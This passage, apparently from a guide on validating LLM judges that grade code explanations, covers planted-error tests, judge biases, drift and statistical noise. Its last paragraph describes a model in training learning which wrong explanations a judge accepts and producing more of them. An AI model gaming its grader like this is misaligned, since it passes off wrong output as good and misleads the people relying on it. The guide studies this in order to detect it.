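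The reordering check works only when the sentences don't depend on each other. Moving "Returns `best`" to the beginning of the line-by-line account would make it false, so its score should fall.

Errors that judges are known to make are a good source of alterations. In the DevBench test, the judge and the human average differed by more than 2 points on 50 of the 450 completions, and the researchers sorted these by cause:

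| Direction | Cause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judge too high | Plausible code with a subtle logical error, such as a wrong boundary | 19 |
| Judge too high | Extra code that the task didn't call for | 12 |
| Judge too low | Mostly short, accurate comments without optional parts, such as a list of parameters | 13 |
| Judge too low | Correct code in an unusual style | 6 |

For explanations, a team could change "from 1 to the end" to "from 2 to the end" in the line-by-line account, add true but irrelevant sentences, or shorten a long correct explanation so that it states only the code's purpose.

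The judge should also score some texts twice without any change. If the two scores often differ by a point, a drop from 5 to 4 after an alteration means little. A person has to confirm that each planted error is false, but the scoring is inexpensive. At 2 cents per judgment, scoring a hundred explanations in eight versions each, including the original, would cost about $16.

A judge that misses the planted errors isn't ready for use. Even a judge that catches them may miss real errors, because a changed word can be easier to spot than a misunderstanding that runs through a whole explanation. It therefore still needs to be tested on the 60 real wrong explanations.

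### What to repeat after a change

When only the judge changes, the team can test the new one on explanations that people have already scored. Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered questions and judged both sets of answers, and each rated the other's answers higher than its own. Claude gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 6.77 out of 10 and its own 5.88, while GPT-4o gave Claude's answers 7.21 and its own 7.08.

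A new assistant or a new kind of code needs new human scores, because the old calibration set contains none of the new explanations. Even a change of programming language can matter, as the DevBench judge's correlation with people was 0.87 for Python and 0.74 for C#. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends running its test separately in each setting and correcting for the total number of comparisons.

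Rerunning the grader on the altered explanations takes little effort, so a team can do it after every change. But once the team has rejected several prompts or judges because of their results on the human-scored test set, that set has become part of the tuning data, and the team needs new explanations for the next test.

### Different uses need different standards

A judge that ranks assistants has to be equally strict with all of them, so the team should compare its scores with human scores separately for each assistant. The team also needs to know what the score measures. On DevBench, the judge gave Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions an average of 9.26 out of 10, although none of them passed the tests. GPT-5.5's completions averaged 6.16, and 34% passed. The judge was scoring relevance and helpfulness, not correctness, so its scores aren't necessarily wrong, but ranking the models by them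 wouldn't show which one writes working C#. A judge that scores how helpful an explanation sounds could rank explainers just as misleadingly.

To track one assistant over time, the team has to keep the judge, prompt and rubric fixed. Rescoring the same few dozen explanations each month would show whether the judge has drifted. A change in the assistant's average score also has to be larger than the judge's random error. In Sivapiran and Uddin's study, further training raised one model's average score for explaining code from 8.32 to 8.48 and another's from 6.19 to 7.53, with each average covering 100 problems. If the judge's random error on a single answer is typically 2 points, the difference between two such averages has an error of about 0.28. The first rise, of 0.16, could easily be noise, while the second, of 1.34, is almost five times as large as the error.

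Grading individual explanations is more demanding because errors don't average out. Suppose 7.5% of explanations are wrong, and the judge passes 5% of the wrong ones and rejects 4% of the right ones. About 1 in 240 of the explanations it passes will be wrong, which may be good enough for documentation. But about a third of the explanations it rejects will be right, so a teacher would need to let students appeal.

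A judge has to meet the strictest standard when its scores are used to train a model, because training pushes the model toward whatever the judge scores highly, including wrong explanations. Best-of-n sampling, a simpler technique that Sivapiran and Uddin describe, has the same weakness. A model writes several answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If a judge passes 5% of wrong explanations and a model writes 20 wrong ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Training can make the problem worse, since the model may learn which kinds of wrong explanation pass and write more of them. A false acceptance rate measured before training then no longer applies. People would have to score new explanations at regular intervals during training, and the team should stop if the judge's scores keep rising while the human scores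 don't.
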